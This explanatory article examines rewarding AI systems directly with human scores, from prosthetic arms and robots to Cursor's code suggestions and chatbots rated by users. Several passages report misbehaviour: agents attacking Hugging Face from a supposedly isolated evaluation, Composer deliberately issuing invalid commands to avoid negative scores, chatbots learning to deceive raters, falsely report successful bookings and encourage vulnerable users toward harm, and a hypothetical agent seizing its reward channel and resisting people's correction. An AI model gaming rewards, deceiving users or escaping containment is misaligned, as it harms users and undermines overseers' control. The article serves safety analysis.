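Suppose a powered arm is learning to fetch a cup. Its hand starts 40 centimetres from the user's face, moves at up to 0.5 metres per second and takes 0.1 seconds to stop. A trainer who takes 0.8 seconds to react would be 0.1 seconds too late. Capping the speed at 0.25 metres per second would give the trainer 0.7 seconds to spare. A sensor that checks the distance every 5 milliseconds has about 0.7 seconds to spare even at full speed, if it can find the user's head. The table below shows what the engineer might then decide, and any figures in it are invented.

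| Hazard | Choice | Protection during training | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand swings at the user's face | Limit and block | A speed cap of 0.25 m/s, an automatic stop 15 cm from the head, and a stop button for the trainer | Slow contact if the sensor fails and the trainer is distracted |
| The arm pins someone's fingers to the table | Limit and block | A force cap, and an automatic retreat when the arm meets resistance | Pain from a permitted force on an injured hand |
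| The motor overheats | Limit | A temperature cut-out | The arm may drop the cup when the power goes off |
| The arm spills hot tea on the user | Limit, then score | Lukewarm water in a plastic cup | The engineer has to repeat the procedure before anyone uses hot tea |
| The arm bumps a padded table | Score | A penalty from the trainer | Some bumps while the arm learns |
| The reach is slow or jerky | Score | Ordinary positive and negative scores | The arm may stay slow or jerky for a while |

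Blocking a dangerous action requires a safe one to replace it, and stopping isn't always safe. If a robot arm is pinning someone's fingers, it has to back away, because stopping would keep them pinned.

The program must also keep blocking separate from scoring. Suppose the arm starts to swing at the user, the automatic stop works, and the trainer presses +1 because the arm stopped in time. If the program credits that score to the action the policy proposed, it rewards the swing. The log should therefore record both the proposed action and the one the arm carried out. The proposed swing should get a penalty, as blocked actions did in the Atari experiments, or the policy may never learn to avoid it.

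### Safety cases for training

Developers of computer-using AI agents have started to combine similar protections. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

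According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. These roughly match scoring, limiting and blocking. Alignment training includes not rewarding an agent for cheating at its task. Containment restricts what the agent can reach, mainly by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Monitoring looks for dangerous actions as they happen, alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically. The guidelines apply only to training with reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model.

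After its agents attacked Hugging Face from an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated, OpenAI had good reason to call for several protections at once. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) concluded that sandboxing alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models. OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases, that frontier training should have no live internet access, and that its strongest models now repeatedly try to break out of the training environment so that engineers can find the gaps. These are the company's own descriptions, and an outside reviewer would still need to see the evidence behind each safety case.

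## Uses in prosthetics, rehabilitation and robotics

Direct human reward suits powered limbs because the controller has to fit one person's body, and that person can usually tell whether a movement was the one they wanted. Pilarski and colleagues designed their method for amputees, and Jagodnik and colleagues designed theirs for people with paralysis, but both teams trained simulated arms with volunteers who were not patients. More recently, roboticists have trained physical arms with simpler scores, where a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

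### An arm driven by recorded muscle signals

The muscle signals that drove Pilarski's simulated arm were prerecorded. On two days, the volunteer spent about five minutes reaching, relaxing and pulling back an arm, changing position every ten seconds. One recording was used for training and the other for testing.

Training lasted 300,000 steps. The policy learned to control each joint separately for 100,000 steps and then both together. At 5 milliseconds a step, training covered 25 minutes of arm movement, but the trainer spent less than ten minutes on it. The simulation must have run faster than real time, or the trainer left some of the movement unscored.

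Key presses are rare compared with 200 updates a second, so the program let each reward fade over the steps that followed:

$$r_{t+1} = 0.01\,r_t + r^h,$$

where $r^h$ is the trainer's +0.5 or −0.5, or zero if the trainer pressed nothing. Pilarski and colleagues found that without this addition the policy did not settle. With the numbers they give, however, a reward of 0.5 falls to 0.005 after one step and to 0.00005 after two. It has practically gone within 10 milliseconds, which is far too short to bridge a human reaction time. The addition may have helped because each key press lasted many steps, or the printed formula may contain a mistake. A reward that kept half its strength after half a second would need a factor of about 0.993 instead of 0.01.

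The trained arm stayed close to its target angles most of the time on both recordings. A comparison run did about as well after 750,000 steps with a programmed reward of +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of their targets and −0.5 otherwise. The researchers chose the length of each run and compared the results only on graphs, so the comparison doesn't show that a person teaches faster than a program. They also don't report how many times the trainer pressed a key.

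The human-trained arm made some consistent errors, such as always stopping the elbow slightly too high or too low. Pilarski and colleagues attribute most of these to the trainer, who had to judge by eye what was good enough. This could help an amputee, since the arm would learn the posture its user prefers, but it would be a problem if an error were harmful yet too small for the trainer to see.

The arm was simulated, so nobody was at risk, but on a real arm it would matter that the policy still chose its movements partly at random after training. Speed commands ranged from −1023 to 1023. Their random spread started at 1023 and fell below 1 when the arm was relaxed, but it was still as high as 200 when the arm reached out and 400 (39% of full speed) when it pulled back. More training reduced the spread further.

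The trainer may also lose interest. If the rewards for a familiar movement stop, the critic's predictions become wrong and the policy varies its movements more. Pilarski and colleagues see this as a way to detect that the user wants something new, but they warn that prolonged inconsistency could spoil a good policy. A tired user could therefore make the arm less predictable by not pressing the keys. Freezing the policy between training sessions would prevent this.

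### Live muscle signals and a physical robot

*Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) describes an experiment with live muscle signals and a physical robot arm. A healthy 28-year-old man wore an armband that measured his forearm muscle activity. He flexed and relaxed his wrist in time with the right arm of a Nao, a small humanoid robot, while the robot's left elbow learned to follow the same pattern. He also gave the rewards, pressing one key for +1 and another for −0.5. Each run lasted 40,000 steps, or about 20 minutes.

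The researchers compared four kinds of reward: a fixed programmed reward for being on target, a programmed reward that penalized larger errors more, the man's key presses alone, and his key presses added to the fixed reward. The arm was least accurate when it learned from key presses alone. Adding them to the fixed reward looked more promising. In one run that the researchers describe as representative, the arm followed the pattern almost perfectly after about 15,000 steps, or seven and a half minutes.

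Mathewson and Pilarski call these results preliminary. The data come from one person and a small number of runs, and some of the comparisons are between a physical robot and a simulated one. The poor result for human reward alone still matters, because the man had to control the arm and judge it at the same time, as a prosthesis user would. He found this mentally demanding. The program also used the same fading formula as in 2011, with the same factor of 0.01.

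The robot was not attached to him, and the program limited how far its elbow could turn in one step. A prosthesis that made the same mistakes would be attached to its user.

### Rating reaches for a paralysed arm

Functional electrical stimulation moves a paralysed limb by passing current through its nerves and muscles. Jagodnik and colleagues wanted a controller that could do this for people paralysed below the neck. They halved the strength of the three muscles that bend the joints of their simulated arm, to imitate the wasting that follows paralysis. The policy began as a copy of a standard controller, which got the weakened arm to its target in only 40% of the training reaches.

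Ten adults under 40, none with an impairment that affected the task, each rated 2,500 reaches, 500 in each of five one-hour sessions. Each session after the first continued with the policy from the previous one. The program multiplied each rating by 20 before adding it to the automated reward for saving effort and staying near the target. The researchers chose this weight so that the ratings would have a real effect while the automated reward still supported basic learning.

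For comparison, an automated rule rated reaches from −2 to +2 in place of a person. A reach earned +2 if the hand finished on the target, had stayed there for at least 100 milliseconds and had overshot only slightly on the way. It earned +1 if the hand finished on the target after a larger overshoot, and −1 if the hand touched the target and left again. The largest overshoots earned −2. A third group of arms learned from this automated reward alone.

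From the second session on, arms trained with human ratings succeeded more often than arms trained on the automated reward alone. Their success rate rose by about 4 percentage points per session. The researchers then switched learning off and tested the trained arms on 500 new reaches.

| Controller | Success | Time to reach the target and stay there | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with human ratings | 98.3% | 1.01 s | 12.8 cm |
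| Trained with the rule's ratings | 99.2% | 0.95 s | 11.6 cm |
| Standard controller | 43.0% | 1.36 s | 12.9 cm |

The rule did slightly better than the people on all three measures (p = 0.03 for each). Jagodnik and colleagues therefore recommend first training a controller in simulation with the rule, then using human ratings to adjust it to its user. That is sensible, but the test favoured the rule because it mostly measured what the rule rewards. People can also judge whether a movement looks natural, which the study did not measure.

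The overshoot figures are the most important for safety. A reach counted as a success if the hand was resting on the target at the end, so an arm could succeed 98% of the time and still swing an average of 12.8 centimetres away from the target after first reaching it. If the target were a cup held near the user's mouth, the hand could hit the user's face, and someone paralysed below the neck could not push it away. Arms trained with human ratings overshot almost as far as the standard controller, although the comparison is unfair to the trained arms because the average leaves out reaches that never got to the target, and the standard controller had many more of those.

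In the study's preliminary experiments, a rating scale with five levels led to better learning than one with three, and seven levels were about as good as five. The researchers chose five partly because more levels might have confused people and slowed them down.

The study measured consistency by having each participant rate the same video of 50 reaches before and after every session, ten times in all. Participants who rated more consistently did not train better arms (correlation 0.03, p = 0.93). But with ten people, only a correlation above about 0.65 would have been statistically significant, so the study could have missed a substantial effect of consistency.

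Eight of the ten raters gave more positive ratings than negative ones, but generous raters did no better or worse than strict ones. The task's design probably explains this. Every reach lasted exactly two seconds and received one rating, so the arm could not gain extra reward by delaying, and no positive circuit could form. A generous rater raised every reach's rating by roughly the same amount, which the critic learned to predict.

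As the arms improved, the rule's ratings rose steadily, but the people's ratings rose much less. The six stricter raters raised theirs by an average of only 0.05 points between the first session and the last. They seem to have raised their standards as the arm got better, which is another case of policy-dependent feedback, but this did not stop the arm from learning in this task.

Jagodnik and colleagues propose testing their controller next on people with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs), whose arms may have muscle spasms or stiff joints that the simulation lacks. Participants in the study gave their ratings by clicking a mouse. People paralysed below the neck cannot do this by hand, so they would need another way to give rewards, which would have its own delays and errors.

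### A wheelchair with a reward based on heart rate

In *PulseRide*, Zahid, Scott and colleagues (2025) added motors to a manual wheelchair and trained a policy while people were riding in it. The policy learned when to help the user push and for how long. The aim was to keep the user moderately active, without the strain of pushing unaided or the inactivity of a fully powered chair.

Ten people tried the wheelchair on slate and carpet. Each first pushed it at low, medium and high effort for 135 seconds, so that the program could set a personal target range. They then pushed for another 20 minutes while phone messages prompted them to go faster or slower, which gave the policy varied situations to learn from. Compared with an unpowered wheelchair, the trained system kept some users in the moderate range for up to 71.7% longer. On average, it reduced muscle contractions by 42% on slate and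 25% on carpet.

Zahid and colleagues call their method human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, but a program calculated the reward from body signals, and nobody scored the wheelchair's behaviour. The program rewarded moderate exertion. This makes the system easy to use because people don't have to remember to give feedback, but heart rate doesn't show whether they approve of what the chair is doing. Fear also raises heart rate, so if the chair frightened someone by speeding up, the program might count the reaction as effort and make the chair go faster still.

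The researchers protected the riders with physical safeguards: a speed cap of 2.5 metres per second (9 kilometres per hour), a cut-off switch near the armrest and a remote kill switch. The policy could not brake or reverse, so the rider remained responsible for stopping and steering.

### Marking each attempt as a success or a failure

Many robot tasks have an obvious end point, such as a plug being in its socket, so a person can score a whole attempt with a single 1 or 0. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, used such scores to train a physical robot arm to press a button, push a cube into a marked area and lift a cube. An operator decided whether each attempt had succeeded, reset the objects in a new position and could take over the arm with a hand controller. People had also recorded one demonstration of each of the first two tasks and ten of the third.

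Training took about an hour per task. The arm made 15,000 moves at ten per second, which took 25 minutes, and resetting the objects probably took much of the remaining time. If an attempt lasted ten seconds on average, the operator gave about 150 scores. The researchers then tested each policy 20 times.

| Method | Press the button | Push the cube | Lift the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard algorithm | 45% | 0% | 0% |
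| MoDem, which plans ahead and learns from demonstrations | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| DEMO³, which also divides tasks into stages | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| SLOPE | 100% | 65% | 65% |

With only 20 tests, a result of 65% (13 successes) is compatible with a true rate between about 41% and 85%. SLOPE's lead at pushing the cube is convincing, but its lead over MoDem at lifting it, 13 successes to 7, could be chance. The operator's intervention rate ranged from 7.3% for the button to 21.3% for lifting the cube, so none of these arms learned from success scores alone.

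One score at the end says little about the moves that led to it. SLOPE therefore adds a reward for progress:

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $r$ is the operator's score, $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a move, and Φ is an estimate of how promising a state is, taken from what the robot has learned so far. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a move towards the cube raises Φ from 0.5 to 0.6. The robot earns an extra 0.094. If it then moves back, it loses 0.105, so pacing back and forth costs slightly more than it earns. A progress reward of this form can't create a positive circuit, which makes it a safer way to fill in missing scores than asking a trainer to praise every step.

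However, the operator's scores influence the policy through a reward model, which SLOPE trains to predict the combined reward and uses to plan the next few moves. The operator scores what the robot has done, and the model scores moves it could make next.

SLOPE is also deliberately optimistic. When it learns how promising a state is, it penalises underestimates slightly more than overestimates, in a ratio of 55 to 45. This helps because early successes are rare and the failures would otherwise outweigh them. Li and colleagues warn that this optimism may encourage risky behaviour in dangerous places the robot has not visited. Pessimism is therefore safer for safety-critical training. In their experiments, a separate safety layer limited the arm's speed and kept it inside a fixed workspace.

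A success mark also ignores any near miss along the way, so a dangerous task still needs a separate harm button.

### Replacing the operator's verdict with a rule

The same 1 or 0 can come from a program. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They wrote a rule for each task to recognise success. For candy scooping, the program used the colours in the camera image to check that the raised scoop held candy, then confirmed that enough of it had disappeared over the target container.

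If the pretrained model could not already do a task reasonably well, people demonstrated the task until the model succeeded about 40% of the time. The robot was then trained with reinforcement learning while a person corrected it with a hand controller, often at first and eventually not at all. Dong and colleagues report 30 successes in 30 tests on every task, after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data. The tasks included putting a flower into a wine bottle and knocking a pool ball into a pocket. People judged the final tests, so the perfect scores don't depend on the rules.

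The rules were more than 95% accurate. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose a rule misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures. If the robot succeeds in 40% of attempts, about 7% of rewarded attempts are really failures. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, about five out of six rewarded attempts are failures. An imperfect rule is therefore much safer to use when the robot starts from a competent policy. For a policy that starts from nothing, it is better to have a person confirm the first successes.

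A third way to get success scores is to train a neural network classifier to recognise success in images. Li and colleagues describe this as the common alternative to human labels, and Dong and colleagues say their system can use one. Such a classifier is a reward model with only two possible scores, so a robot can learn to exploit its mistakes.

Dong and colleagues contrast their method, which trains the policy while the robot works, with π\*0.6, a Physical Intelligence model that learns offline from data collected beforehand. A person who sees an offline-trained robot do something dangerous can stop it, but the policy won't learn from that judgement until the next round of training.

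### The cost of having someone always there

Many of these systems build on HIL-SERL, in which an operator watches the robot throughout training and corrects it when it goes wrong, and the program adds the corrections to its training data. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that this becomes impractical as tasks get longer and harder, because operators get tired, react at varying speeds and cost money for every hour of training.

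AutoSERL replaces the operator's corrections with a single recorded demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant stretch of the recorded path, the program guides it back, unless that would undo progress. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten corrections, the program stops correcting it.

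The researchers tested this on six tasks with two physical robots. The table compares it with HIL-SERL and with SERL, an earlier version without corrections. Both started with 20 demonstrations. The times are the minutes of training needed to succeed in all 50 tests.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL | SERL's successes after AutoSERL's training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min | 20 of 50 |
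| Insert a power plug | 8 min | 8 min | 0 of 50 |
| Hang up a coat hanger | 33 min | 48 min | 0 of 50 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min | 6 of 50 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min | 0 of 50 |
| Open a drawer | 45 min | 45 min | 0 of 50 |

Automatic corrections worked at least as well as human ones on five of the six tasks. In the power plug task, the robot learned to finish in 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration. Every object started in the same place in these tasks, but when the researchers varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres, AutoSERL still learned more reliably than SERL.

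AutoSERL removes the need for quick reactions, but people still had to judge every success and mark it by hand, so the experiments don't show that a robot can train unattended. Liu and colleagues also did not measure how tired their operators became or how their reactions changed. Their case against constant supervision is plausible, but it rests on the training times and common sense.

Partial automation can be worse than none. When the researchers kept the guidance but removed the recovery from getting stuck, the robot did worse than with SERL, because the guidance led it into positions it could not get out of. When they left the corrections on throughout training, the drawer-opening policy peaked at about 19,500 steps and then got worse, partly because it had come to rely on the corrections.

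For safety, the recorded path is a poor substitute for an operator because it avoids only the obstacles that were present during recording. If a colleague later reaches across the table, the program doesn't detect the colleague's hand and may pull the arm towards it. An operator would see the hand and stop the arm. AutoSERL's corrections are best seen as a way to speed up learning, and they don't replace limits and automatic stops.

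### Feasible, but not yet shown to be safer

These studies are good evidence that people can supply enough scores for short physical tasks. The work took between ten minutes and five hours, and even a single success mark per attempt was useful. The evidence is weaker for using human scores alone, which worked for Pilarski's arm and for the TurtleBot that learned with COACH but came last in the comparison on the Nao robot. The other studies added a programmed reward, demonstrations or corrections, and an engineer should plan to do the same.

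These studies don't show that direct human reward prevents accidents. The researchers rightly made the training safe by other means, such as simulation, speed limits, a fixed workspace or a kill switch, so safety never depended on the human scores. The success rates don't show it either. By the rule of three, 50 successes in 50 tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, and a plug missing its socket is a very different failure from an arm hitting someone.

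Jagodnik and colleagues compared scores from people with scores from a written rule, Li and colleagues compared learning algorithms, and Liu and colleagues compared human corrections with automatic ones. None of these comparisons shows whether direct scores are safer than a reward model. To test that, researchers would have to give both methods the same trainers and the same number of hours, and then count dangerous movements.

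A simulated arm would be enough for a first comparison of the two methods. Suppose an arm trained with a reward model swings at its user's face once in 1,000 reaches, and an arm trained on direct scores does so half as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to test each arm on about 47,000 reaches. At two seconds per reach, that is 26 hours of movement per arm, which a simulation can run much faster. They would also need several trainers for each method, because one careful trainer could easily affect the results more than the method does.

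## User ratings as rewards, and systems that learn to influence the rater

The trainers in those robot studies had to set aside time to score the robot, which limited how much it could learn. People who use a product watch its behaviour anyway, so a company that counts their clicks as scores can collect huge numbers of human rewards for almost nothing. But users are busy with something else and often can't see what the system has done on their behalf. If the system also talks to them, it can influence the scores they give.

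### Cobot and its 254 trainers

Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chatted. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes how users trained it. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two people, starting a word game called a roll call or staying silent. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Hugging or spanking Cobot also counted as reward or punishment, but for less. Cobot credited each score directly to its latest action, without using a reward model.

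From May to October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of them gave 20 or fewer, while one, User M, gave 594. To keep heavy users from dominating, the researchers trained a separate policy for each user and blended the policies of whoever was in the room.

For most users, Cobot's policy stayed close to random choice, because they had given too few scores or had no consistent preferences. For User M, who liked roll calls, Cobot chose them 99% of the time, compared with 22% by chance. User S gave only 69 scores, but they raised the share of comments on the room's mood from 11% to 38%. When either user entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what that person liked.

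Meanwhile, Cobot's average reward fell. Users M and S scored it less often as it learned their preferences, since there was less to correct. Others may have got bored, because a new feature in LambdaMOO could soon become an irritant. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was a poor measure of success and compared each user's scores with the learned policy instead. A company that counts complaints about a dangerous product has the same difficulty, because fewer complaints may mean that the product has improved or that the people it upset have left.

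### Code suggestions that users accept or reject

Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The company's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) says that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Not every request leads to a suggestion, but the programmer accepts or rejects each one that appears.

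Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The policy therefore maximizes its reward by showing suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance and showing nothing otherwise. Rewards of 0.4 for an accepted suggestion and −0.6 for a rejected one would raise the threshold to 60%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size, among other things.

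Cursor considered training a separate model to predict which suggestions users would accept and hide the weak ones, but chose direct human reward, updating the policy from users' accepts and rejections. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open re-creation of the method, also without a reward model. The re-creation records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit, so it would record one for a programmer who spends 15 seconds checking a long suggestion before accepting it.

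Cursor reports that the new policy made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but users saw fewer bad ones. For example, if users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79.

When a programmer accepts a suggestion, it shows that the code looked useful at that moment. If one of 100 accepted suggestions has a serious security flaw, the batch still earns 75 points, the same as if none did. The method also needs scores for suggestions from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each new version to users and collect their reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round. Testing new versions on users is reasonable for code suggestions, which a programmer can ignore, but it would be reckless for a drug pump because every update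 would be tested on patients.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

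How much the thumbs ratings contributed is still uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. The accounts also don't make clear how new the practice was. The first says OpenAI teaches its models with signals such as thumbs ratings, while the second says the update introduced an additional signal from those ratings.

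Neither account specifies whether the ratings were used in training directly or through a reward model. But OpenAI says that the model writes new responses during training, which are then scored with reward signals. No user has seen those responses, so we can infer that a model probably had to predict how users would rate them.

Using the ratings directly might not have helped. Before the launch, OpenAI had let a small number of users try the update, and their direct reactions to its responses were positive. Some expert testers had said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users liked it. Such user tests include thumbs ratings among their measures, so this one was unlikely to reveal a fault that thumbs ratings encourage.

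### Why the incentive remains without a reward model

Suppose a system gives correct answers with probability $q$. People approve a share $t$ of its correct answers and a share $f$ of its wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is then

$$qt + (1-q)f.$$

Training can raise the approval rate by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more convincing. Suppose 50% of answers are correct ($q$), and raters approve 90% of correct answers ($t$) and 41% of wrong ones ($f$). The approval rate is then 65.5%. If wrong answers become persuasive enough to raise $f$ to 65%, approval rises to 77.5%. To get the same increase through accuracy alone, the system would have to raise $q$ from 50% to about 74%. Even without a learned reward model, training favours whichever change raises approval first, as long as a person's approval is the reward.

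Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs ratings with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad and uses no separate reward model. In each round, users talked to the latest version of the chatbot and rated its answers, and training made the praised answers more likely. Language models played the users, so the experiment tests the incentive to influence raters but doesn't show how often real people would give such ratings.

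| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip, with a booking tool that fails | No mention of the failure | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
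| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree with extreme views |

The starting model had been through safety training and was mostly harmless, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues accept that the third setting is unrealistic.

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them. Suppose, for illustration, that these users rate encouragement +1 and honest advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. The average rating is then 0.96 if the chatbot gives everyone honest advice, −0.96 if it encourages everyone, and 1 if it gives each group what that group rewards. Training therefore favours targeting, but targeting raises the average by only 0.04 over honest advice, which a company could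 easily overlook.

The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original chatbot on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to prevent the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the total.

### People who approved more wrong answers

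*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect with human evaluators. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare how often evaluators approved the model's output with how often it was correct, before and after RLHF training.

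| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on verdicts about this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general model of human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

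Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

The last row matters most for direct human reward because the training it describes used no learned reward model. A pilot study had found that people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers wrote a rule that rewarded programs for passing simple tests. The trained model wrote programs that passed those tests, and often the evaluators' own new tests, but failed harder ones. Its programs were also harder to read, so the evaluators depended more on testing. They spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's and still made more mistakes.

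When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often and became more accurate. The problem therefore came mainly from rewarding answers that looked correct. A person giving rewards directly, with the same few minutes and simple tests, would also reward answers that looked correct. The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then, so the exact percentages may not carry over to today's systems.

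### What real users have rewarded since

People can attach a heart to a reply from the chatbot in Meta's apps. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. Using the hearts directly was impractical because only about one message in 1,000 received one, so an update on 128 replies would usually have contained none.

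The researchers compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each. Giving the predicted hearts a small weight raised the rate of real hearts by 9.7% and lowered the average helpfulness score by 4%. A larger weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%. Replies became more cheerful, but the version with the larger weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to people who were still talking. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

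The reward model was only part of the problem. Its scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in real hearts. Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one, so using the hearts directly as rewards would also have rewarded farewells. The 28% gain was small in absolute terms, at about 280 extra hearts per million replies, yet every user got the new style.

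Cursor has since extended its method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported that the company turned users' responses into rewards and could release a new version every five hours. They don't say whether a learned model takes part in that conversion. They do describe two loopholes that Composer found:

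- The program threw away examples in which Composer gave an invalid command. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to give one on purpose, because it then received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.
- Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor noticed that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward.

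In both cases, Composer avoided a bad score by keeping its work from being judged. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the raters are real users, because cheating that would pass a benchmark is less likely to satisfy people trying to finish a job. This holds for failures that users notice, such as an agent that won't write code, but much less for a false claim that a booking has succeeded, which the traveller may not discover until they reach the airport.

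### Would an advanced agent seize the reward?

When a system uses flattery or false claims to get a higher rating, a person still decides the rating. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would probably go further and take control of the process that delivers its reward.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses, that its reward depends on the number on the box or that it depends on whatever number is in front of the camera. The agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Under direct human reward, the trainer's judgement corresponds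 to the box and the key press to the camera, so the agent faces the same question of whether its reward comes from pleasing the trainer or from the signal that the key sends.

Suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step by working honestly and gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance. If the card works, the agent can earn 1 per step from then on. With 1,000 steps left, trying the card gains 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 on average and loses at most 0.8. Once the trick works, the agent also has a reason to stop people from taking the card away. More resources would always make the reward slightly more secure, which is why Cohen and colleagues think the outcome could be catastrophic.

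The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of experiments into account.
- It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended.
- Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
- Some action available to the agent would give it control of the reward.
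- It can outmanoeuvre the people who try to stop it.

One reply, made by Alex Turner in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), is that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and a trained network need not represent reward at all, let alone pursue it as a goal. For example, a prosthetic arm that has never touched the trainer's keyboard has never been rewarded for doing so, and it doesn't plan experiments to find out where its rewards come from.

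This reply is good for simple learners but weaker for agents that plan, or that explore widely enough to find the trick by accident. Composer did not need a theory of its reward to discover invalid commands. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have searched for details of their scorer, though this was not during training.

The third assumption may also be false. A system trained on a great deal of human writing might start out strongly inclined to interpret rewards as people intend them. Nobody has shown how strong this tendency is or whether it survives long training. Engineers can work more concretely on the final assumption, because an agent that can't reach the scoring equipment or contact anyone has fewer ways to win.

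Cohen and colleagues also discuss designs that may avoid the problem, including agents that imitate people and agents that plan only a short way ahead. In the example, an agent that maximizes reward over only one step would work, because the expected reward is 0.8 for working and 0.1 for holding up the card. The argument doesn't show that present systems will seize their rewards, but it explains why replacing a reward model with a person offers no protection against an agent that could seize them.

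### Checking outcomes later

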